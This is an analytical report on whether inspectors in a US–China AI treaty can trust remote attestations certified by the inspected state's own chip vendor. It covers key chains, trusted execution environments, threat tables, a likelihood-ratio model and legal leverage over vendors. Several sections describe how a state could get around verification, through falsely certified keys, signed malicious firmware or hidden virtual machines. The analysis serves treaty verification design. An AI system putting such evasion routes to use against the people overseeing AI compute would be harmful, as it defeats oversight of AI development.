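# Which AI treaty verification tasks can rely on attestation from the inspected state's own hardware vendor

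## Attestation, hardware vendors and the parties to an inspection

In remote attestation, a computer chip gives a distant party signed evidence of the software it is running. Companies use it to decide whether to trust a machine they do not control with their secrets. Researchers who study arms control for artificial intelligence have taken it up because it might let an inspector learn what the chips in a rival's data centre did without seeing the AI models on them.

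An attestation is a signed statement that is only as trustworthy as the company that certified the chip's key. In an agreement between rival states, that company may be the inspected state's own vendor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe obstacles to verification by the chips themselves, especially between the United States and China. How much this matters depends on what the attestation is used for and who would be harmed if it were false.

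### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to run its AI model on a machine in someone else's data centre. The model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, are worth stealing, so the developer sends them encrypted and keeps the decryption key. The developer should release the key only to a machine that will hide the weights from the data centre's operator.

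In the factory, the vendor (the company that designs the chip) puts a unique secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. By signing, the vendor promises that the key is in a genuine chip. Usually several keys form a chain, in which the vendor's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key, which may certify a further key that signs the attestations. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that without the chain, a checker knows only that some key signed the data. An attestation's root of trust is the hardware, keys and certificates that must be trustworthy for the attestation to mean anything.

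When the machine starts, it takes measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. A small program in read-only memory runs first. It hashes the next piece of software, records the result and only then hands over control; that piece does the same for its successor, up through the firmware and the bootloader to the core of the operating system. The record sits in a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite. In the common scheme the new value of the register is

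R′ = H(R ‖ m)

where R is the old value, m is the hash of the component about to run, ‖ joins the two end to end and H is the hash function. The final value depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. A doctored bootloader cannot wipe out its own trace, because its hash entered the register before it ran.

The developer now sends the machine a nonce, a fresh random number. The chip puts the nonce, the measurements and its firmware version into a report and signs it. Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could save a report made while the machine ran the right software and replay it after changing the software. The report can also include a public key that the machine has just generated, so that the developer can encrypt a reply that only that machine can read.

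The developer then checks that the certificates chain up to the vendor's root key, the signature is valid for the report, the nonce matches the one it sent, the measurements equal the values it expects, and the firmware version has no known vulnerabilities. If every check passes, the developer releases the decryption key and the machine decrypts the model.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested these checks on a software simulation of a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that stores measurements and signs them. A fresh report from a machine in the right state passed. A report with an altered model fingerprint failed the comparison with expected values, and an old report failed the check against a new nonce. The checker also rejected a valid report with a forged record of an AI agent's action attached. The trial shows that the logic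 of these three checks works on simulated hardware, but all four cases used an uncompromised signing key.

A report alone does not keep the weights secret, because the operator could still read them from memory while the model is running. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to prevent this. It is a hardware-isolated area of the chip that keeps code and data from the machine's operator and attests to what runs there. Current server processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way, encrypting whatever they send to the memory chips. But large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar accelerators, which have their own memory. The accelerator therefore needs its own protected mode, key and report, along with an encrypted link to the main processor. A developer that sends a model to such a machine has two reports to check, often from two vendors.

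Even an honest report has limited scope. It identifies the software by its hash, so someone still has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles into the program with that hash. It covers only what the designers chose to measure, which may not include the model's weights. A measurement taken at launch can miss later changes. The report also covers only one protected environment, and the machine may be running others.

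### The roles in the internet standard

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives these parties common names and describes an architecture for any make of chip. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The document is informational and binds no one, but the industry has adopted much of its vocabulary.

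| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | In the developer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The machine in the data centre |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's keys and abilities | The chip vendor |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The vendor for its firmware, the developer for its own software |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with endorsements and expected values | A checking service |
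| Relying party | Acts on the result | The developer, which releases the key |

The word "verifier" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In RFC 9334, it means a checking service, which may be a program on the developer's own computer. In Baker and colleagues' work, the Verifier is a government body or a third party that checks whether a treaty party, the Prover, is keeping its promises. The terms "inspecting state" and "inspected state" are safer for the treaty parties. An inspecting state that draws conclusions from an attestation is a relying party in RFC 9334's terms and, like any other relying party, needs a verifier in the technical sense.

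Birkholz and colleagues describe protecting a machine-learning model as one use of attestation. In their example, a manufacturer ships devices that run its model and wants to hide the model from attackers, who may include the customer. The manufacturer's server releases the model, or the key to it, after a successful attestation. The relying party here is the owner of the secret.

The endorser is typically the chip's manufacturer, though the standard does not require this. A checking service can store the keys of particular devices and trust only those devices. It then has to establish that trust in some other way, by asking an endorser at the time or by analysing the device's security.

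### What Chinese and American vendors offer

Vendor attestation is not unique to American chips. Hygon, a Chinese company that makes server processors and an AI accelerator called the DCU, publishes code for checking its attestations in a library, *csv-rs 0.1.0*. For a DCU, the Hygon root key certifies the Hygon signing key, which certifies a chip endorsement key, which signs the report. The library's checking function first compares the 64-byte challenge in the report with the one the checker sent, then verifies each signature, starting from the root. It leaves checking the measured software to the caller. The library includes a copy of the root certificate and can use the chip's serial number to fetch the signing key and endorsement key certificates from a Hygon server.

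Hygon's server processors use one more key, the platform endorsement key, to sign reports about protected virtual machines. Each report contains the challenge, a launch measurement and the policy under which the virtual machine runs, and a newer format adds registers for measurements taken while it runs. Hygon uses the Chinese cryptographic algorithms SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashes, while American vendors use others, but the sequence of steps is the same. The Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud describes the last step on Hygon hardware, in which a service holds the key to an encrypted software image and passes that key into the virtual machine only after checking the attestation.

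Huawei's Kunpeng server processors follow the same order. Kunpeng's *Remote Attestation* describes a procedure in which the user calculates the expected measurement of the virtual machine from the files they sent to the host. A remote attestation server supplies the certificate chain and the expected measurement for the underlying platform. If both measurements match the expected values, the user can return the key that unlocks the virtual machine's main file system. The user can therefore vouch for the virtual machine's software, but depends on whoever runs the server to vouch for the platform's firmware.

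To get an attestation report from the newer Kunpeng 950, the user writes a random 64-byte challenge to one file and reads the report and the device certificate from two others, according to Kunpeng's *Obtaining the Remote Attestation Report*. Kunpeng's *Introduction* to the same kit says it can also bring attached devices inside the protected environment, and lists protecting AI models as a use. In March 2026, Kunpeng's *What's New* added guidance on confidential computing with GPUs for an existing product line. Huawei researchers have also designed a protected mode for the company's Ascend AI accelerators.

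AMD's key hierarchy seems much like Hygon's, with a root key, a signing key and a key for each chip. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* states that the chip's certificate also records the firmware's security patch level. A checker can therefore reject machines with known flaws. Intel's attestations chain to Intel's root, and the open-source checker *dcap-qvl 0.6.1* can verify them offline once it has Intel's supporting data.

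NVIDIA, an American designer of AI accelerators, has a separate attestation chain for its GPUs. NVIDIA's 2026 documentation treats a GPU in confidential-computing mode as a trusted execution environment alongside those of AMD and Intel, and requires attestation before the remote party releases any secret. The software company Red Hat lets customers check these GPUs through NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, but Red Hat's *Discover* labels this feature a technology preview that may be incomplete. A customer who uses the service trusts NVIDIA for both the certificate and the check.

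The software that checks attestation evidence need not come from the hardware vendor. Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* describes an open-source service that appraises evidence from Intel, AMD, Arm and Hygon hardware. A Chinese or American inspector could read its source code and run it. But the inspector would still rely on the vendor's keys, because a Hygon report is verified against Hygon's root key and an Intel report against Intel's.

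Some engineers want to rely less on the processor's vendor. In a blog post published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in October 2025, they propose combining the processor's own report with one from a TPM whose certificate comes from a third party. This gives the relying party a second signature from someone else. A first version already runs in production on Hygon machines. The processor still isolates and encrypts memory, so the relying party still has to trust the processor's vendor for that part.

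### What an inspector has to check

Baker and colleagues assume that verification starts from declarations. A state or its companies report which large groups of AI chips they own and what they used them for, with protection for their secrets. A group counts as large if it has thousands of high-end chips, and a use counts as large if it keeps that many running for several months. From this starting point, Baker and colleagues derive four tasks for the inspecting state.

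1. Confirm that declared models and outputs came about as claimed. If a developer declares that a cluster trained a certain model on certain data, the cluster must really have done so, and not have trained something else.
2. Confirm that declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. Test results belong here: a developer may declare its model truthfully while the model fails a safety test.
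3. Account for all large-scale use of known data centres. Every declaration can be true and the list still incomplete, if the same chips also did work that nobody declared.
4. Find hidden clusters of chips, whether they stand alone or occupy an undeclared part of a known site.

A state that succeeds at all four tasks can conclude that the other side has not broken the rules by using AI chips on a large scale. Failing at any one leaves a gap, and a state that wants to cheat will look for the largest gap. Baker and colleagues think signed records from the chips could serve the first three tasks, if the chips' security features were much stronger than they are now. Such records don't help with hidden clusters, because a chip that nobody knows about sends no report. Baker and colleagues suggest addressing hidden clusters by tracking chips from the factory, gathering intelligence, or building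 chips that refuse forbidden jobs.

Secrecy adds two tasks. The testing arrangement has to protect the model's weights, because the inspected state will not hand them to a rival. It may also have to hide the inspecting state's test questions, because a developer who sees them in advance could tune the model to pass. In principle, a trusted execution environment can do both. Each side sends its secret in encrypted form to a program that both have read beforehand, and the program releases only a small result, such as pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has used this kind of technology in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined, but those parties were cooperating, and rival states would place far greater demands on the same hardware.

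One machine may run the whole test, but the parties that need its attestation to be true have opposed interests. A leak of the weights hurts the model owner (the developer and its state), while a leak of the questions or a false test result hurts the inspecting state.

### Two states, two vendors, two developers

Suppose the United States and China agree to test every new frontier model for how much it could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and to allow wide release only if the risk is manageable. Each state has an AI developer whose weights it wants to keep secret. The American chip vendor is NVIDIA and the Chinese one is Huawei. In May 2026, Yicai reported in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List* that Huawei's Ascend accelerators were on China's first list of AI chips certified as "secure and reliable". Hygon, also on the list, would work equally well in this example.

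An attestation is "own-vendor" when the company that certifies it is from the inspected state. Huawei's attestations are own-vendor when American inspectors check a Chinese data centre that uses Huawei chips. Attestations from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel are likewise own-vendor when Chinese inspectors check an American data centre that uses those companies' chips. China has no more reason to trust NVIDIA's certificate than the United States has to trust Huawei's, since either government might pressure its vendor to certify a false report.

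A machine's attestation can come from a vendor outside the country where the machine is located. Alibaba Cloud documents GPU attestation for hardware with NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. If such a machine were in a Chinese data centre under American inspection, the GPU's attestation would come from the inspecting state's vendor. A machine that paired a Huawei processor with an NVIDIA GPU would produce two attestations, one from each state's vendor.

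A model may also be tested abroad. For example, the American developer might send its encrypted model to a site in China, where Chinese inspectors will test it on NVIDIA hardware. The United States is the inspected state, and China is the host, the party with physical custody of the machine. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer checks NVIDIA's attestation to make sure the host cannot read the weights, so it relies on a vendor from its own country. The Chinese inspectors may use the same attestation to check that the agreed test ran on the agreed model, but they would then be relying on a vendor from the rival state they are inspecting.

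## Finding who relies on an attestation and who could falsify it

The American developer and the Chinese inspectors in the last example rely on the same NVIDIA attestation for different claims. It should reassure the developer a good deal and the inspectors much less. So we have to judge whether an attestation is trustworthy separately for each claim.

An assessor first identifies four parties: the relying party, the party that gains if the claim is false, the host and the vendor. The assessor then checks whether the party that gains can direct the vendor through law, ownership or quiet pressure. If so, the attestation adds little to that party's own word. Otherwise, it is as strong as the chip's defences against everyone else.

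| Claim | Relying party | Gains if the claim is false | Host | Vendor | Can the party that gains direct the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rented machine hides a customer's data from the cloud company | The customer | The cloud company | The cloud company | AMD | Unlikely |
| A Chinese cluster trained only the declared model | The United States | China | A Chinese company | Huawei | Probably |
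| A machine in China hides an American model's weights | The American developer | China | China | NVIDIA | Unlikely |
| The agreed test ran on that American model | China | The United States | China | NVIDIA | Probably |

The last column assumes that a government can direct companies in its own jurisdiction but not those in a rival's. That assumption needs testing, and the evidence for it comes later in the report.

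The host matters because what someone needs in order to cheat depends on the claim. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can in principle produce valid reports for any measurements without having the chip. A state that runs its own data centre and directs its own vendor therefore has everything it needs to mislead an inspector about what ran there. To steal weights, someone must also be in a position to receive them. If the inspectors have custody of the machine, they can watch where its reports come from, so the main worry is the chip and its firmware.

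"The party that gains" may be a company rather than a government. A Chinese developer might break the rules without Beijing's knowledge, and because it would have no power over Huawei, Huawei's attestation could expose it. Baker and colleagues list distinguishing corporate violations from government-backed ones as an unsolved problem in verification. The distinction matters here because own-vendor attestation can help catch private violators but is weak evidence of violations that the state backs.

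An attestation can also wrongly show a violation. Suppose American inspectors check a Chinese data centre full of NVIDIA chips. China would struggle to get a false pass from NVIDIA. But the United States has power over NVIDIA and might one day want a false failure, perhaps as grounds for leaving the agreement. Using the inspecting state's vendor guards against concealment but exposes the inspected state to false accusations. The questions of who relies on a result and who could falsify it therefore apply to failures as well as passes.

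### The assumption that operator and chip maker will not collude

In commercial use, falsifying a report would take collusion between the computer's operator and the chip's manufacturer, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). A dishonest operator of rented computers could otherwise look at the customer's data, or run a different program from the one requested and send back false results. With a trusted execution environment, the operator could do neither alone, because it has the machine but lacks the secrets inside the chip, while the manufacturer controls the certificates but lacks the machine. A customer who believes the two have too little incentive to collude can be very confident that nobody else sees the data and that the right program is running.

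This belief is sensible in ordinary commerce. A chip maker sells to many competing clouds, has little use for one customer's data, and would lose a great deal if anyone caught it helping an operator spy. According to Gloria Z, confidential computing is meant to guard against an operator or service provider that wants to cut corners for money.

Outsiders can check most of the software in the protected environment against its public source code, but not the processor's microcode or the firmware of its security processor, because the source is closed. Trask and colleagues trust AMD or Intel for these lowest layers. They consider this unavoidable, since the same company's root key signs the attestation anyway. They give two reasons why this trust is limited. The key that signs the report depends on the firmware's security version, so a machine cannot misstate its firmware version and a checker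 can refuse old ones. The closed layers are also the same for every user of the hardware, so an operator cannot tailor them to a chosen victim.

Both arguments work well against an operator but are much weaker against the vendor, which writes the firmware and assigns the version numbers. Uniformity also does little to help an inspecting state, because that state relies on every chip in the inspected state's data centres. A fault common to all the chips would be as useful to a cheating government as a fault targeted at a single machine.

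The larger difficulty is that, in an arms control agreement, the operator and the chip maker may answer to the same government. Baker and colleagues assume that hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude against the inspector in a coordinated government effort. This rules out many of the usual ways of gaining assurance, which depend on trusting at least one of those companies. Several of the computer security experts they interviewed said that this differed from the threats security experts normally plan for. As of early 2025, most of the specific research problems it raises were receiving little or no work. Commercial pressure may not fill the gap, because, as Gloria Z notes, a company gains little from making its product robust against such extreme adversaries.

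An attestation guarantee that holds for one user can fail for another, even on the same chip. An American bank renting a machine in an American data centre and a Chinese inspector checking that data centre may receive reports in the same format, signed under the same root key. The bank can reasonably assume that the cloud company and the chip maker will not conspire against it, but the inspector has to consider that the US government might ask them to falsify the reports.

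The commercial assumption that the operator and the vendor will not collude still holds in some treaty settings. When an American model runs at a Chinese site on an American chip, the operator answers to the Chinese government and the vendor to the American one, so collusion is, if anything, less likely than between two ordinary companies in the same market. Political rivalry therefore strengthens the assumption when a state sends its secrets to a rival's data centre, although it undermines the assumption when a state inspects one.

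Sokolov writes that hardware attestation shifts trust rather than eliminating the need for it, because one still has to trust the vendor's endorsements and the independence of whoever checks the report. That independence can be limited even among cooperating parties. In Trask and colleagues' pilot, Google owned the model, operated the cloud and supplied the services that signed and verified the attestation report, which they acknowledge increases the trust placed in Google.

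Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sees a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access to the chips. He recommends a standard of tamper evidence, comparable to the verification work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which tampering may be possible but should leave traces that inspectors can find. This standard is realistic against an owner who alters a chip after delivery, but it does much less against a vendor. A chip that left the factory with a hidden function shows no signs of later tampering, and a false certificate leaves no mark on the chip.

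### Where a vendor's state has leverage

A government that wanted false attestations could ask its vendor to misuse powers that the vendor needs for its normal business, so it would not have to break any cryptography.

The most direct of these is certifying keys. A relying party cannot tell remotely whether a certified key is inside a chip, so if the vendor certifies a key held outside one, every later step in the check still succeeds. Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of this hardware to accept, and sees no settled solution. Using more keys from more parties would spread the trust, and extra safeguards could make fraud easier to notice. Relying parties would still have to place some trust in whoever certified the chip, unless the key comes from the chip's physical peculiarities.

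Vendors also sign firmware, and many chips will not start unless their lowest-level software carries an approved signature, typically the vendor's. This helps protect against thieves and dishonest operators. But the firmware also helps measure the software that runs above it, so a government that could get altered firmware signed could undermine those measurements. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware might use this role to conceal that it is malicious. They suggest that it may be possible to revoke the vendor's signing authority and transfer it to a verifier chosen under the agreement. Removing the vendor's control over signing would still not show that the chip itself was trustworthy.

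Whoever designs the chip could falsify attestations at a deeper level, by hiding a function in the design. Research on hardware security often assumes that the designer is honest and the factory is not, so it is enough to check that the finished chip matches the design. If the designer is also suspect, an inspector has to establish that the design itself contains no hidden function. Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that remote attestation should give robust results if nobody has violated the root of trust, but they know of no way to confirm that it is intact in a finished advanced chip without destroying the chip.

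A checker also needs information from outside the chip. The vendor commonly supplies the expected values for the chip's firmware and the notices that revoke leaked keys and old versions. A vendor under instruction could list the wrong firmware as approved, or be slow to revoke a key that it knows to be compromised. It could also cause the false failure described earlier by revoking the certificates of machines that should pass or refusing to answer a rival's queries.

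An inspecting state can rely less on the vendor by running its own checking software, keeping its own list of acceptable versions and refusing machines that don't meet it. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides create the expected values together by emulating a compliant start-up inside a confidential computing environment. This also reduces reliance on the vendor, though the two sides would still need hardware they both trust to run the emulation.

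Some of these powers are easier to abuse than others. Changing a chip's design takes years and a large engineering team, and the change appears in every copy the company sells. Certifying one false key might involve only a handful of people and leave nothing in the data centre for an inspector to find. An inspecting state that worries mainly about hidden circuits may therefore be focusing on the harder form of abuse. Baker and colleagues also mention that a vendor might publish false performance figures, which is an abuse that does not involve attestation. If a chip is faster than its vendor admits, a schedule that looks full has room for undeclared work.

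### What a passing report is worth

How much should an inspector learn from a passing report if the vendor might be compromised? The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often cheats pass with how often honest sites pass:

odds of cheating after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of cheats ÷ pass rate of honest sites)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector initially sees a 10% chance that a site is cheating, or odds of 1 to 9. Honest sites pass 99% of the time and otherwise fail because of faults and mistakes. If cheats pass only 5% of the time, the ratio of the cheats' pass rate to the honest sites' is 0.05 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.05, and a pass cuts the probability of cheating from 10% to about 0.6%. If cheats pass 98% of the time, the ratio is about 0.99 and the probability falls only to about 9.9%, so the inspector learns almost nothing from a valid signature.

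A failure is also weaker evidence of cheating in the second case. It raises the probability of cheating to about 18%, compared with about 91% in the first case, because most failures now come from honest sites with faulty equipment.

The pass rate of cheats depends mostly on the vendor. Call *c* the chance that a state which is cheating can also get its vendor to cover for it. Suppose that a covered cheat passes 99% of the time, like an honest site, and an uncovered one passes 5% of the time. Then the overall pass rate of cheats is 0.99*c* + 0.05(1 − *c*), and the same 10% suspicion gives these results:

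| Chance that a cheating state can direct the vendor | Pass rate of cheats | Probability of cheating after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 52% | 5.5% |
| 90% | 89.6% | 9.1% |

Even a 10% chance that the vendor is colluding nearly triples the suspicion that remains after a pass. But at 50%, a pass still cuts the original suspicion almost in half, so an inspector does not have to treat own-vendor attestation as worthless merely because collusion is possible.

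Repeating the check does little to address the risk that the vendor is covering for a cheat. If the vendor is honest, a second independent pass lowers the probability of cheating from 0.6% to about 0.03%. If there is a 50% chance that the vendor would always cover for a cheat, further passes cannot lower the probability below about 5.3%. The same limit applies to ten thousand chips that report through one vendor, because they all depend on that vendor's honesty. To lower the probability further, the inspector needs evidence that the vendor does not control.

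The relevant probability is how likely a government is to obtain a false certificate once it has decided to break a major security agreement and needs to hide the violation. Vendors in general may almost never falsify certificates, but a government in that position has an unusually strong reason to ask its vendor for a false one.

### Whether a vendor would serve its state

Chinese law gives the government broad grounds to ask organisations for help. Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires any organisation or citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep its secrets. It also promises state protection to those who help. According to China Justice Observer, a website that summarises Chinese legislation, intelligence departments may require any relevant organisation to give necessary support. The website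 also describes duties to provide facilities or other assistance for state security work and to support the security organs, the police and relevant military bodies.

None of these passages mentions chips or signing keys, and "in accordance with the law" leaves some room to argue about limits. But the duties cover Huawei and Hygon like everyone else, and words such as "support" and "assistance" are so broad that an American inspector could not rule out a demand for a false certificate. The duty of secrecy would also discourage the company from warning anyone.

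The American powers are narrower on paper, and they are changing. For years the best known was Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let the government direct communications companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Goitein (2026) testified that an April 2024 law had extended this obligation to "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay in force until they expire, and that the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of activity in March. The government can still ask that court to compel a company, and the court can hold the company in contempt if it refuses. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers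 Before New Congress* (2026) reported in November that senior Democrats were pushing to restore the power before the new Congress met.

The lapse probably matters less for a treaty than it seems to, because after the old directives expire, the government can still seek individual orders if it shows probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Inspectors working for the Chinese government seem to fit that description. The more serious limit is that these laws concern surveillance, and handing over communications is different from signing a false statement about a chip.

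A similar question came up in American courts in 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone by writing special software and signing it so that the phone would accept it. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether such an order was lawful. A Chinese inspector could worry that the American government tried to compel a company's signature, but take some comfort that the company resisted in public. That comfort would be limited, because orders from the surveillance court are classified and a secret demand would not produce a public fight.

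A government may not need legal power over a vendor if it secretly owns the company. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so the agencies could read customers' messages. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA continued until 2018. The customers relied on machines in their own buildings, but the agencies that gained from the weakness owned the vendor.

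Customers could infer little about who directed the company from its Swiss nationality, though Switzerland's neutrality was part of its appeal. Treaty parties therefore cannot assume that a vendor from a third country is safe, and they still need to establish who can direct it. Major powers were already considering who was behind a manufacturer when they chose security equipment. The Soviet Union and China never became customers, reportedly because they suspected the company's ties to the West.

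Still, Crypto AG is only one case and an imperfect comparison. It was a small private firm that two intelligence agencies could buy secretly, which would be impossible with NVIDIA. The affair is better evidence that governments value this kind of access and can conceal it for decades than that any particular chip company would provide it.

Its export business is one reason a vendor might refuse to certify false keys. If it were caught, every foreign customer would have a reason to leave, and its government might hesitate to sacrifice a leading national company. This restraint should be stronger for a vendor with large foreign sales than for one that sells mostly at home. But it works only if the vendor expects to be discovered, and the history of Crypto AG suggests that even suspicion may not lose a vendor much business. Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine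 months. Several customers suspended their contracts afterwards, but Iran soon resumed buying.

The risk of leaks also discourages falsification. Baker and colleagues judge that the success of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and the same reasoning applies inside a chip company. A hidden function in a chip's design would have to stay secret even though many engineers could notice it, and some of them will later move to competitors or other countries. Far fewer people need to keep quiet about a false certificate, so the fear of leaks protects best against hidden functions, which are the slowest and most expensive kind of fraud.

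Foreign manufacturing has a similar weakness. According to Ansari, three companies dominated the production of advanced logic chips as of 2023: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Harack and colleagues add that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines that cutting-edge chips require. An American designer that uses TSMC sends its layout to engineers outside American jurisdiction, who might notice something odd or at least keep a record of it. But the factory builds the layout it receives and has no particular reason to search billions of transistors for an undeclared purpose. It also has no say over which firmware or certificates the designer signs later. A Chinese designer that uses a Chinese factory lacks even this outside check. Ansari expects manufacturing to become less concentrated, which would weaken the check further.

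*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding tamper-proof security devices to AI chips and does not rely on any of these restraints. It says that, to be trusted by all parties, the devices would have to be fully open source, auditable and robust against tampering by states.

The evidence suggests that a vendor would probably help its own government in a crisis. A cautious inspector would therefore work from the lower half of the table in the invented example, where a pass changes little. The vendor is less likely to help when its foreign rival is the party that gains. China has no ordinary legal hold over NVIDIA, does not own it, and would be asking an American company to betray an American developer. China could still try theft, infiltration or bribery, and the risk is real. Trask and colleagues note that the root of trust breaks if a chip's secrets leak or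 the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys. But the vendor and its government both want to stop such attacks.

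## Checking the inspected state's declarations about its own data centres

Suppose China declares that a data centre of Huawei chips trained one model in the spring, has served that model to customers ever since, and did nothing else. American inspectors ask for proof, and the chips produce signed reports that match the declaration. China can probably direct Huawei and would benefit from false reports, so the match should lower the inspectors' suspicion only slightly. The same applies to Chinese inspectors reading reports from NVIDIA chips.

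A declaration contains several kinds of claim, and a state has a different reason to lie about each. For training runs, Baker and colleagues imagine chips that sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which code and data produced which model. A state that wanted to exceed a training limit could have its vendor certify a key held outside any chip, then use that key to sign a history in which one oversized run appears as several small ones. For deployed models, the certificates would state which model produced which outputs. A state might want to lie about this so that it could submit a weak model for testing while serving a stronger one.

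To account for total chip use, each chip could count the certificates it issues, so that an operator could not delete one undetected. But the vendor writes the firmware that does the counting. Hidden sites send no attestations, so for those a vendor can at best offer its sales records, which show how many chips it made and who bought them. The inspected state may be able to tell the vendor what to put in both the firmware and the records.

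*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a spy agency and a manufacturer acting together could add a fake trusted execution environment to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing, even if they could not decrypt the contents of a genuine one already running. The fake would be enough for a state to support a false declaration about its data centres.

### What an honest vendor's report leaves out

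Even if Huawei would never sign a false report, including under orders, inspectors still would not know whether the reports they received covered everything.

An attestation describes one protected virtual machine. Gloria Z notes that the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, could start a second virtual machine that runs a different model or skips the agreed monitoring. The first machine cannot report on the second, because the hardware isolates them from each other. The technology relies on that isolation to keep secrets, so stronger isolation would not help here.

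Gloria Z worked out what this could mean in a project for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. A data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The declarations make every chip look fully occupied, but 1% of the capacity is doing something else:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

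10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The figure of 10²⁴ operations comes from MIRI's draft of a treaty led by the United States and China, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would prohibit training runs above that size and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The hidden 1% would exceed 10²² operations in just over a day.

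| Share of capacity left out | Equivalent in chips | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 100 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 5% | 500 | 6 hours | 23 days |

These times assume that the chips run at full speed. Baker and colleagues say developers commonly achieve around half the theoretical maximum in training, which would double all the times in the table. Even so, the inspectors' margin is very small. Over a year, 10,000 such chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so to rule out a single prohibited run, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the site's capacity. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to account for all but about 0.03%.

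How much this matters depends on the rule. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the computing they would allow. But a hundred unaccounted-for chips would hardly matter for a rule about the large-scale uses that concern Baker and colleagues.

An honest vendor could narrow the gap by building chips that run only with the monitoring firmware loaded and that slow down unless inspectors regularly confirm receipt of the chips' certificates. Baker and colleagues describe both ideas, but also describe how an operator could attack them by mixing modified chips into a cluster of compliant ones and having the modified chips exchange data off the record. Compliant chips would therefore have to check their neighbours before working with them. Current chips don't offer all these features in a form that would withstand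 a determined state. If the vendor is dishonest, all of these remedies fail together, because the vendor supplies them all.

### What own-vendor reports are still good for

A government can use its own vendor's attestations to police its own developers, because the developers don't control what the vendor signs. This could improve on existing oversight. Ansari finds that rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have depended on computing figures that companies report about themselves, and that none of the three has an independent technical way to check them.

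A regulator that relied on attestations would have to collect them from every machine a developer uses. A simpler method, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes, has the same weakness. Auditors would use cloud companies' billing and usage records to work out how much computing each customer used. They would multiply the chips' peak speed by the fraction of that speed in use, the seconds of use and the number of chips. A customer could stay below the limit at each of several clouds, so the cloud companies would probably have to share information. Attestation also fails if the developer designs its own chips, as Google does, because the company would then be vouching for itself.

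A rival state benefits from this only indirectly. A government with good records of its companies' work can make more accurate declarations and catch a rogue developer sooner. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations by such developers, so that failing to report one would count against the government if inspectors found it first.

Nuclear inspections have a similar division of labour. Safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty require each state to keep a national system of accounting for its nuclear material. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the committee that designed these agreements in 1970 wanted international safeguards to build on the work of a national organisation in each state. The US Department of Energy sponsored an *International training course on nuclear materials accountability for safeguards purposes*,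 which taught participants to run one system for both national and international purposes. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* helps states keep accounts that the agency can verify.

The IAEA calls states' declarations the basis for its verification work, but it does not take them as proof. According to Nuclear Engineering International, IAEA inspectors count fuel assemblies and rods, make their own measurements, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records. An attestation from the inspected state's own hardware vendor may be accurate and useful to that state's government, but a foreign inspector still has to check it against other evidence.

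The comparison with nuclear inspections is weaker on timing. A fuel rod is usually still there when inspectors arrive, but a finished training run leaves nothing to count or weigh. Someone has to measure the chips while they are running, or at least make a record that nobody can change afterwards.

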